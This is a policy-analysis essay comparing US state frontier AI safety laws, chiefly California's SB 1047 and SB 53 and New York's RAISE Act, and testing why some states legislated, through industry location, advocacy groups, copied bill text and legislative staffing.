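Californian politicians say that hosting the industry is a reason to act. Senator Wiener's office launched SB 1047 in February 2024 with a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, in which it said that "no state is better equipped" for the job. The release also quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who called California a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that the state's position as a global technology leader gave it "a unique opportunity to provide a blueprint" for policy elsewhere.

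These are mostly claims about expertise and leadership, though, which are not quite the same as responsibility. Nobody in them argues that California owes the rest of the country protection from its companies. Newsom came closest when he said the law would give Californians, "and by extension, the nation," more confidence in how companies develop these models. Wiener did use the word "responsibility" in a statement in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, but he meant a responsibility to support innovation while adding guardrails.

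Bores couldn't argue from hosting the labs, and in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* argued from cybersecurity instead. Bores wrote that a company that spends six months testing a model loses customers to one that spends three, so next time it also tests for three. New York had faced the same problem with data security and solved it by setting minimum standards, in 2017 for financial institutions and in 2019 for any business that handles New Yorkers' information. Companies did not leave ("Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware"). Bores added that New York had "led on AI research," but the argument would work about as well without that claim.

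Governor Hochul came closer to an industry argument when she said, in a statement reported by Government Technology, that the law created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states." She grouped New York with California as a tech state, which is a much broader category than a state with a frontier lab.

Politicians in both states also said that Congress had failed to act. In TechSpective's *Prudent guardrails for the AI race* (2025), Bores said that states can move faster than the federal government, and that New York had passed about 774 bills in 2023. They may well have been sincere, but Congress's inaction affected all fifty states, so it can't explain why these two went first.

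### Power over resident companies

A state might regulate the labs because no other state can. This explanation is the easiest to check because it depends on whom the laws cover.

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold, and reserves its heavier duties for companies above the revenue threshold, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Neither test mentions where a developer is headquartered. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) notes that the California law has no specific language about what a developer does in California.

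New York's law requires only a weak connection with the state. Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers a frontier model only if somebody develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so offering one to customers in the state should be enough. Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

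Suppose a company has trained a model above the threshold and has $1 billion in annual revenue. Its position under the wording of the two laws is as follows.

| Where the company does all its work | Does it offer the model in New York? | California's law | New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Yes | Applies | Applies |
| San Francisco | No | Applies | Does not apply |
| Seattle | Yes | Applies | Applies |
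| New York City | No | Applies | Applies, because the company developed the model there |

A California court would need some link between the Seattle company and California to hear a case, but selling to Californians would normally be enough. The only company in the table that avoids either law does so by not serving customers in New York, and a company with a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to give up those customers.

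New York's drafters clearly had out-of-state companies in mind. Large developers must file a statement that gives the address of their principal place of business and, separately, of any offices in New York. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all based in California, as the sort of companies the law covers in practice. The law exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed group that provides computing power for research. New York is therefore mainly regulating companies from other states, and those companies must share the cost of the state office that oversees them. Its maximum fine for repeat violations is $3 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

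Where the labs are located may still matter in two smaller ways, the first of which is legal risk. Courts read the US Constitution's commerce clause as limiting how far a state can burden trade between states, a doctrine known as the Dormant Commerce Clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's in-state wording could help the law survive a challenge under this doctrine. California probably faces less risk when it regulates a San Francisco lab, since most of the regulated conduct happens in California. That could make a legislature with labs in its own state a little more willing to regulate. But the risk didn't deter New York's legislature, and one sentence of drafting dealt with at least part of it.

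Location could also matter through employment. California's whistleblower protections sit in its Labor Code, and state labour law mostly protects people who work in the state, so these protections are most useful where the labs have their staff. New York's law has none, but an earlier version of RAISE did, so their absence gives the theory little support. Connecticut, which has no frontier lab, passed whistleblower protections and little else.

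A state's power over an AI company comes mainly from the company's customers there. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, expected the California, New York and Michigan bills to have influence beyond their borders because of the states' size and importance. But size doesn't explain which states acted either, since Texas and Florida both have more people than New York.

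The laws' reliance on publication raises another difficulty for this view. DLA Piper points out that a safety plan published for California is available to everyone else too. A state with no labs can therefore wait for California to act and get much of the benefit without passing a law of its own. This explains fairly well why so few states have passed these laws, but it makes New York's decision more puzzling.

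### Investors and journalists

If local investors and media put the subject on the agenda, one would expect local coverage to rise before the bill, investors to ask for one, or at least the sponsor to mention either. Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, described nearly the opposite. After publishing the bill's outline in 2023, Wiener texted the link to venture capitalists and senior people in technology to ask what they thought, and got very little feedback. About three more months of near silence followed the formal introduction in February 2024. Then a few large social media accounts belonging to accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, attacked the bill, and it began to draw widespread comment. Wiener has an interest in telling it this way, because opponents accused the bill's supporters of working in secret. But if this version is roughly right, the attention came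 after the bill.

The fight over SB 1047 had made frontier AI a familiar subject in state politics by the time Bores and Gounardes introduced RAISE, and that publicity could have helped the later bills. But the publicity was national. The New York Times has its newsroom in Manhattan, but a legislator in Nebraska can read it as easily as one in Albany. This explanation works only if local journalists or investors influence their own state's legislators in a way they don't influence other states' legislators, and neither Bores nor Hochul mentioned anything like that.

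### How much the stated reasons are worth

Wiener has given different reasons to different audiences, as politicians do. The release that launched SB 1047 promised to promote the growth of California's AI industry. After the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, called it a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations." *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), from his congressional campaign, calls San Francisco "the AI capital of the world" and presents him as someone who can take on Big Tech. These positions are compatible, and Wiener may hold all of them, so no single statement shows which reason motivated him.

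A stated reason is better evidence if it describes events that other people can check, or if acting on it cost the speaker something. Wiener's story about the dinners does fairly well. The New York Times reported on the salons in 2024, and Wiener says that the fight over SB 1047 lost him supporters. The story is also flattering, since it has experts seeking the senator out, and the podcast recorded it after SB 53 had become law. I would still expect it to be broadly true. (Whether the same bill would have appeared without the dinners is another matter, and Wiener may not know either.)

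Newsom's statements are weaker evidence. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the governor's office, has a section on the state's "AI dominance," as one would expect from a governor who has just put new duties on powerful constituents and wants to reassure them. The industry's presence also can't explain why Newsom signed SB 53, because California hosted the same industry a year earlier, when he vetoed SB 1047.

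Hochul's phrase about leading tech states has a similar problem. "Unified benchmark" describes the bargain over the bill's text well, but it doesn't explain why New York wanted a law to begin with. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had proposed replacing the whole text with the exact wording of California's weaker law, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. Industry lobbyists had been asking for state laws to match, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

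The statements show which arguments each politician expected to persuade people. In California, the presence of the labs was an argument for the bill. The sponsors in New York had to make their case without that argument, and by Bores's count they won the support of nearly every Democrat and a majority of Republicans in the legislature.

### What New York has

New York has a good deal of AI business. Google and Meta employ many engineers in Manhattan, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and Runway, which makes video-generation models, have their headquarters in the city. Large investors such as Thrive Capital, a major backer of OpenAI, are also based there, along with much of the national press. When Hochul signed RAISE, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) praised her for positioning the state as "home to a vibrant AI ecosystem."

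New York lacks the headquarters of a leading lab and is far behind California on most other measures. California had 15.7 per cent of US job postings in AI in 2024, Texas 8.8 per cent and New York 5.8 per cent, according to Newsom's office, which cites Stanford's AI Index. The office adds that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI startups that year. California also has 32 of the top 50 AI companies, according to a Forbes list cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). Texas's larger share of job postings counts against explaining New York's law by the size of its AI workforce.

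A supporter of the industry explanation can reasonably reply that headquarters are too narrow a measure, because investors and media are also part of the industry. Under this broader definition, the explanation fits New York, but broadening the definition also creates a problem.

| What counts as having an AI industry | States that count | How many of the three laws it covers | States that don't fit |
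|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of a frontier lab | California, Washington, Texas | 1 | New York and Illinois have laws; Washington and Texas don't |
| One of the three largest shares of AI job postings | California, Texas, New York | 2 | Illinois has a law; Texas doesn't |
| A lab headquarters, or a national centre of investment and media | California, Washington, Texas, New York | 2 | Illinois has a law; Washington and Texas don't |
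| Any large technology sector | Perhaps 20 states, including Illinois | 3 | Most of the states that count have no law |

Illinois has universities, trading firms and a respectable number of AI startups, so it could also be counted as a state with an AI industry, and all three laws would then come from such states. But a definition that broad also covers most of the country's technology workers, and laws could easily fall within it by chance. If three laws were scattered at random among the fifty states, all three would land in a given group of four states about once in 5,000 tries, in a group of 20 about once in 17, and in a group of 30 about once in five. Even these figures overstate the evidence for a definition widened after the laws' locations were known, because they assume the group was chosen beforehand.

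The industry explanation can be tested fairly by choosing a measure of the industry's location first and accepting what it predicts. Venture capital would be a fair choice. Massachusetts usually ranks third on that measure, after California and New York, so it should have acted before Illinois. However, Illinois has passed a law, while Massachusetts has only a bill.

A more modest version of the industry explanation is that the labs' location matters for California and other states borrow from California. The final text of RAISE fits this well, since the Carnegie Endowment said it "harmonizes directly" with SB 53. The timing fits less well. New York's legislature passed RAISE, including its duty to publish a safety plan, in June 2025. Wiener proposed adding that duty to SB 53 only in July, as Phillips-Robins and Singer reported that week. Bores and Gounardes could already learn from SB 1047,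 which Phillips-Robins and Singer call the first state or national bill focused specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. New York's decision to have a law therefore owes something to SB 1047, even though that bill failed. The law owes most of its wording to SB 53, but New York's legislators were not simply waiting for that bill.

### Washington State

Washington State is as Democratic as New York and, unlike New York, is home to two large AI developers, Microsoft and Amazon. If Democratic control or the presence of a large developer were enough by itself to produce a frontier safety bill, Washington should have had one early.

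Washington doesn't appear to have had a frontier AI safety bill at all. IAPP's March 2026 list marks none for the state, whose 2026 session ended that month, so the list probably missed little. CSIS's comparison of frontier bills from five states also includes none from Washington, but it leaves out Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, which did have such bills. Both sources could have missed an obscure bill that died without a hearing. In 2025 and 2026, Washington's legislators worked on AI bills about more familiar subjects, including companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated content, disclosure of training data, and discrimination by automated systems.

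Microsoft and Amazon may be the wrong kind of company, since both make most of their money from other things and are better known in AI for renting out computing power and investing in OpenAI and Anthropic than for their own models. The people who invited Wiener to dinner worked at AI labs or had founded startups, in a city where worrying about AI catastrophe was already common, and Seattle has fewer such people. But if that is the reason, the pattern depends on where a particular community of worried people lives, and the location of corporate headquarters is only a rough guide to that.

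One state's failure to produce a bill is weak evidence, and Washington differs from California in other ways. Its legislature is part-time, with regular sessions of 105 days in odd-numbered years and 60 in even-numbered ones, while California's sits for most of the year. A Seattle legislator who became alarmed about AI at a dinner would have had much less time, and fewer staff, to turn that concern into a bill.

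## The view that advocates and well-staffed legislatures explain the pattern

Washington State seems to lack both a community of advocates for a frontier safety law and a legislature with much time to work on one. Perhaps advocates and legislative capacity matter more than party or company headquarters. If so, a frontier safety bill needs a policy entrepreneur, meaning a legislator who will devote effort and political goodwill to an unfamiliar idea. It also needs an organisation that can supply draft text and expert witnesses, and a legislature with enough staff and session days to work through a technical subject. We should then expect the same few groups to back bills in quite different states, the bills to share wording, and the laws to come from the best-staffed legislatures.

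### The groups behind the bills

In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who carries it, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that helps develop and promote it. Committee staff name the sponsors in their analyses. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, now known as Encode. For SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Encode and Economic Security California Action again, along with the Secure AI Project. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and these groups.

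The sponsors had different interests. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, is best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic policy, and in its statement on SB 53 it mentioned wider access to computing power first and the safety rules second. Both California bills included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The cluster would do little directly to prevent a catastrophe, but the plan may have broadened the coalition behind the bills.

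The activist Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020. On its donations page, Encode says it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, though it has accepted donations from ordinary employees at all of those companies. Its listed funders include the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as its funder.

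The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reports in *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) that Encode and the Secure AI Project operate out of Washington, D.C., and San Francisco. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to the Examiner. The article also cites Revanur's 2023 statement that most of Encode's money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. So a good deal of the known money comes from technology fortunes, though not from the AI companies themselves.

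Both groups also worked in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. In Nebraska they hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other in early January 2026, and a Republican senator filed the state's frontier bill on January 15. By mid-March the two groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to Republican Representative Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he filed a bill that both groups supported. Encode later commissioned a poll on the bill and texted the results to voters.

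The Examiner presents this as left-leaning groups driving a wedge between Republicans. The dates suggest the groups knew the bills were coming but don't show who first proposed them. Legislators usually need more than a few days to draft a bill, and a spokesman for the Secure AI Project told the Examiner that the group gets "inbound interest" from elected officials.

In Illinois, the Secure AI Project defended the requirement for outside audits. An industry representative objected that no US company has the credentials to audit frontier models, and the group's representative replied that there are ways to do it (Beecher Local, *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. Advocates had also pushed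 for audits in New York without success, according to MultiState. Illinois's law was the third to pass and the first to require audits. This sequence is consistent with the view that advocates carry proposals from one legislature to the next.

New York's bill texts list only legislators, so the groups behind RAISE are harder to trace. In January 2025 Bores wanted to revive some of SB 1047's ideas, according to an MIT Technology Review article preserved by Longterm Wiki. In *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* (2025), Babwah Brennen told Cristiano Lima-Strong that Bores and Gounardes had tried to address the biggest concerns about SB 1047. The two legislators could have done that with or without an advocacy group's help.

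Encode, the Secure AI Project or both worked on bills in at least five of the eight states that have had a full frontier AI safety bill: California, Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Of those five, only California and Illinois passed laws. Advocates' involvement seems to better explain why legislators file these bills than why the bills pass.

### How to tell that a bill is a copy

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one state to others. Legislators may copy another state, compete with it, learn from its mistakes, or get the same draft from the same advocates. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Lima-Strong that when one state takes a "big swing", legislators elsewhere see where the opposition comes from and adjust.

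Shared wording can show that bills have a common origin, because separate drafters rarely write the same sentences. The table compares the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, with S 2630, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), and the original RAISE text from the New York State Senate.

| Definition | California SB 53 | Massachusetts S 2630 | New York, original RAISE |
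|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the harm | "Catastrophic risk" | "Catastrophic risk" | "Critical harm" |
| People killed or seriously injured | "more than 50 people" | "more than 50 people" | "one hundred or more people" |
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, word for word | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or a model distilled from such a model |

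Distillation means training a new model to reproduce what a larger one has learned. New York's original RAISE bill included distilled models, unlike California's SB 53, so it is not a copy of SB 53. Massachusetts matches California in every row of the table.

Matching definitions don't always show copying, however. California and Massachusetts both define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", but the federal standards agency NIST had already published that phrase. California drafting habits left in the Massachusetts text are better evidence. California divides the sections of its laws into "subdivisions". The part of S 2630 that sets up a Massachusetts innovation fund refers to a "subsection", while the part on frontier models refers to "subdivisions". The lettering in the frontier part also restarts at (a) in the middle of a section, exactly where California's law begins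 a new section, and CalCompute became "MassCompute". The Massachusetts committee filed this text on October 8, 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53.

Shared mistakes are even better evidence. An earlier Massachusetts bill, S 37, adapted the text of SB 1047, and three North Carolina senators then filed a very similar bill. The table compares California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) with the text of Massachusetts's S 37 and North Carolina's *AI Innovation Trust Fund* (2025).

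| Passage | California, August 2024 | Massachusetts, January 2025 | North Carolina, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which altered copies of a model count | "modifications unrelated to fine-tuning" | "modifications related to fine-tuning" | "modifications related to fine-tuning" |
| Limit on fine-tuning | "10^25 integer or floating point operations" | "10^25 or floating point operations" | "10 to the power of 25 or floating point operations" |
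| Keeping the safety plan | "public use plus five years, including records" | "public use, including records" | "public use, including records" |

Changing "unrelated" to "related" reversed the meaning of California's definition and was probably unintentional. A Massachusetts drafter probably left the double comma behind when moving the five-year period to earlier in the sentence. North Carolina's drafters could hardly have made all these mistakes independently while working from SB 1047. They must have used the Massachusetts bill or a draft that both bills drew on, perhaps one from an advocacy group. They made some changes of their own, such as replacing Boston's inflation rate with Raleigh's. They also replaced the computing threshold with the judgement of the state's commerce secretary, so North Carolina's bill belongs with the partial bills.

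Other legislators kept the core provisions they borrowed and added to them. One Illinois bill, SB 3261, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note that it also requires outside audits. They find Michigan's bill closer to the original RAISE. In Massachusetts, *Amendment #166 to H5562* repeats California's text, while *Senate No. 3224* would require an independent evaluation at least once every 120 days.

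Ideas may also have travelled back to California. Babwah Brennen said that after RAISE passed, Wiener revised SB 53 to include some of RAISE's provisions. Wiener credited the recommendations of California's expert working group on frontier AI, as did Encode AI (2025) in its press release. The similarities between the bills could therefore have more than one source.

The eight states with full bills are not eight independent cases, because several of the texts clearly come from SB 1047 or SB 53, and RAISE began partly as an answer to SB 1047. On a strict count, there might be only one independent origin, in California. This weakens any statistical argument that treats each bill as a separate result of local politics or industry. The votes are more independent than the texts, since Illinois legislators still had to decide to pass a bill, whoever had drafted most of it.

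Legislators who copy another state's bill also need less staff, at least to file it. A legislator with one aide can change the name of the state and the enforcing agency in a few days.

### Staff, pay and time

Political scientists call a legislature more "professional" the more closely it resembles Congress in pay, time in session and staff. The usual measure is the Squire index, named after the political scientist Peverill Squire, which averages three ratios:

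Squire score = ⅓ × (pay ÷ pay in Congress + session days ÷ session days in Congress + staff per member ÷ staff per member in Congress)

A legislature that matched Congress on pay, days in session and staff per member would score 1. One with half the pay, 40 per cent of the days and a tenth of the staff per member would score about 0.33.

Langehennig ranked 43 states on this index and counted the AI bills in their regular sessions in 2023 and 2024, using software that picks out keywords. California, Pennsylvania, New York and Massachusetts had the most professional legislatures, and South Dakota, Utah, North Dakota and New Hampshire had the least professional. California, New York and Massachusetts had relatively many AI bills, while North Dakota (ranked 42nd), Kentucky (36th) and Idaho (29th) had one each.

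Langehennig's article doesn't give ranks for four of the states with frontier bills, so the table describes their legislatures instead.

| State | Professionalism | Full frontier bill | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Top four | Yes | Yes |
| New York | Top four | Yes | Yes |
| Massachusetts | Top four | Yes | No |
| Pennsylvania | Top four | No | No |
| Illinois | Full-time legislature, so probably high | Yes | Yes |
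| Michigan | Full-time legislature, so probably high | Yes | No |
| Nebraska | Part-time legislature, so probably lower | Yes | No |
| Tennessee | Part-time legislature, so probably lower | Yes | No |
| Texas | 24th | No | No |
| Utah | Bottom four | Yes | No |

Legislatures at both ends of the ranking have introduced bills, but only those near the top have passed laws. If three of the fifty states were chosen at random to pass laws, at least two would come from a given group of four about once in 70 tries. This calculation, like the similar one for party, overstates the evidence because the laws influenced one another.

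The bill counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a legislature that sits all year files more bills on every subject and Langehennig does not divide the number of AI bills by the total. There are also large exceptions to the pattern: Texas ranked 24th in professionalism but seventh in AI bills, Virginia ranked 33rd in professionalism but fifth in AI bills, and New Jersey ranked sixth in professionalism but 13th in AI bills.

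Party is harder to rule out, because Democrats controlled most of the ten most professional legislatures and Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. Separating the two explanations requires looking at well-staffed legislatures that Democrats don't fully control. Pennsylvania has divided government and Ohio has a full-time legislature under Republicans, and neither has had a full frontier bill. Michigan, which also has divided government, has had a bill but no law. These states fit the party explanation better than the staffing one, but three states are too few to settle much.

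California's committee papers show more directly what staff contribute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 runs to 38 pages. Its staff compared definitions of AI from state, federal and international bodies, because legislators were considering dozens of AI bills and needed consistent terms. In a footnote, they pointed out two words that earlier amendments should have removed, and Wiener agreed to take them out. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered critics of the bill, assuring open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

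A year later, the same committee had an analysis of SB 53 ready for a hearing six days after the bill's last amendments. It lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. A good staff can therefore help opponents weaken a bill as well as its author pass it. SB 1047 originally proposed a state office whose duties included giving legislators technical advice on AI, so even California's legislature may have wanted more expertise.

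Massachusetts is a problem for this explanation. Its legislature is one of the most professional in the country, Senator Barry Finegold took up the issue early, and it had a finished text from California to work from, but the state still has no frontier AI safety law.

### Why advocates choose a state

Advocates have limited money and must choose where to spend it. If they choose states because Democrats govern them or because AI companies are there, party and industry are still the underlying causes of the bills, and the advocates are only the means by which they take effect. For example, a local industry might attract advocates, who then persuade a legislator to file a bill. A researcher who compared only states with equally active advocates would see no effect of industry, but would be wrong to conclude that industry hadn't mattered.

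This objection is strong for California. The Center for AI Safety is based in San Francisco, and lab employees were among the first people to talk to Wiener about the risks. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors cited the number of leading AI companies in California and called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. They evidently saw the industry's location as a reason to want a law there.

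The idea that advocates chose states for their AI industry or Democratic governments is weaker for Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, which have Republican governments and no frontier lab. Party may still have influenced the choice, because the Trump administration would find it harder to dismiss a Republican state's law as a liberal project. Or legislators in those states may have asked advocates for help, as the Secure AI Project's account suggests.

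Advocacy produced bills in those three states that neither Democratic control nor a local lab can explain, but none became law. Either party or legislative capacity could have been the obstacle, since all three states have Republican governments and part-time legislatures. A campaign in Ohio would be a better test, because its Republican legislature works full time.

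## Whether a home AI industry produces safety bills or weakens them

A home AI industry could also work against safety bills, because companies usually resist regulation and tend to have the most influence where they employ the most people. On that reasoning, California should have been the hardest state in which to pass a frontier safety bill. One such bill failed there after OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. A year later, a much lighter one became law with the support of Anthropic, another local lab. So a home industry might make legislators more likely to file a bill and also make the eventual law milder.

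### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than publishing plans and reporting incidents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a means of complete shutdown before it began training a covered model. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

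If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the state could have fined its developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fines would have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat.

By the time the bill passed, Wiener had cut it back, partly at Anthropic's request. In August 2024 he folded a planned AI agency into an existing one and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. He also removed the threat of perjury charges for developers who certified a model as reasonably safe and turned out to be wrong. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model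 would not be liable.

### Who opposed it

Google, Meta and Microsoft sent legislators long letters about the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI* (2024), and OpenAI wrote to oppose it outright. Other critics included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. Tan argued that companies would stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, for fear of having to pay for what other people did with them. Wiener went to Y Combinator's headquarters to defend the bill, but Tan said afterwards that he hadn't changed his mind.

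Anthropic was a cautious exception among the big labs. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but that it was not certain. It still worried that officials could make the audits too rigid and that the attorney general could seek court orders before anyone was harmed.

Some of the opposition to SB 1047 would probably have appeared in any state. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* has eight signatories. Two, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, represent local businesses. Others, such as NetChoice, TechFreedom and R Street, are Washington policy groups that fight technology regulation around the country.

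Eight California Democrats in the US House also asked Newsom to veto the bill. Three of them (Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna) represented parts of Silicon Valley. The other five came from San Diego, Sacramento and the Los Angeles area, so companies in their districts can't fully explain their opposition. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, opposed the bill as well.

### Which objections depended on having an industry

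One way to separate substantive objections from appeals to the state's economy is to ask whether the same objection would have worked in a state with no AI companies.

| Objection to SB 1047 | Who made it | Would it work in a state without AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| The science of testing models is too immature to support legal duties | Lofgren and Eshoo | Yes |
| Developers would stop releasing open models | Tan, Lofgren and Eshoo | Yes |
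| Weapons risks are a job for federal agencies | OpenAI | Yes |
| Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave | OpenAI | No |
| The state would become a bad place to develop AI | Meta | Mostly not |

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) sent the speaker of the State Assembly a letter whose arguments would mostly have applied in any state. They wrote that AI safety is "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that the standards and tests the bill relied on did not yet exist in usable form. To stop someone building a biological weapon, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools. They added that a developer in another state could release an altered open model that Californians could download. But they ended by warning about the "innovation economy of California", and they feared that open-source developers would move elsewhere.

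OpenAI's case against the bill relied more on harm to the state's economy. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) first argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks need federal expertise, and that states would compete with Washington for the few people who have it. It then warned that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It suggested that states could work on deepfakes and bias in hiring, or help to build data centres and power plants. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint.

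The warning about companies leaving is the weakest of these objections, because a lab that moved would still have had to comply if it kept its Californian customers. Wiener made this point about SB 53 in September 2025, when a legislator asked about companies outside the state: "they're all doing business here." But Lofgren suggested that some labs might withhold their models from Californians. A governor may also worry about companies leaving even if the threat isn't very credible.

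### Newsom's veto

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 were mostly about the bill's substance. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned California's many leading AI companies early on, but then promised to take seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry." He later warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but did not predict that companies would leave.

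Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill's rules also did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict rules even for basic tasks. Newsom rejected one of OpenAI's main arguments, that California has no role where AI touches national security. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

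Taken at face value, Newsom's objections to SB 1047 called for a bill that covered some smaller models and depended on how people used them. He later signed SB 53, which does neither. It kept SB 1047's computing threshold and added one for revenue, so it focuses even more on the largest developers. His defenders could reasonably say that a badly targeted rule does less damage when the duties are light. But that would mean he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about what the threshold covered, and his veto message mostly discusses the threshold.

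### What SB 53 left out

The table compares the vetoed bill with two versions of SB 53. One dates from after the July 2025 hearing, when the Assembly committee had just strengthened the bill. Most of the later cuts came in early September.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, after the July hearing | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
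| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned, but the developer must explain its decision | Not banned |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has one | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing costs, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

The fines aren't directly comparable, because SB 1047's fines were mainly for models that caused harm, while SB 53's are for failing to publish, report or follow a plan. Still, a $1 million fine is very small for a company that can spend $1 billion on training a model.

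California State Assembly (2025), the floor analysis of the bill, lists other cuts made in September. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and developers no longer had to publish assessments of models they use only internally and could instead send them to the state in confidence. A few changes made the bill stricter. A catastrophe now meant more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, down from more than 100, and developers below the revenue threshold had to publish some basic safety information.

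Adam Billen of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, testified that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and "stakeholders", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener gave much the same account. Neither named the stakeholders, but City & State New York (2025) attributed the changes to "the wealthy and powerful AI developers."

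### Whether experts asked for a lighter law

SB 53 may be milder because experts recommended a milder approach, regardless of what the companies wanted. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to report on how to regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the group's advice wasn't entirely separate from the earlier fight.

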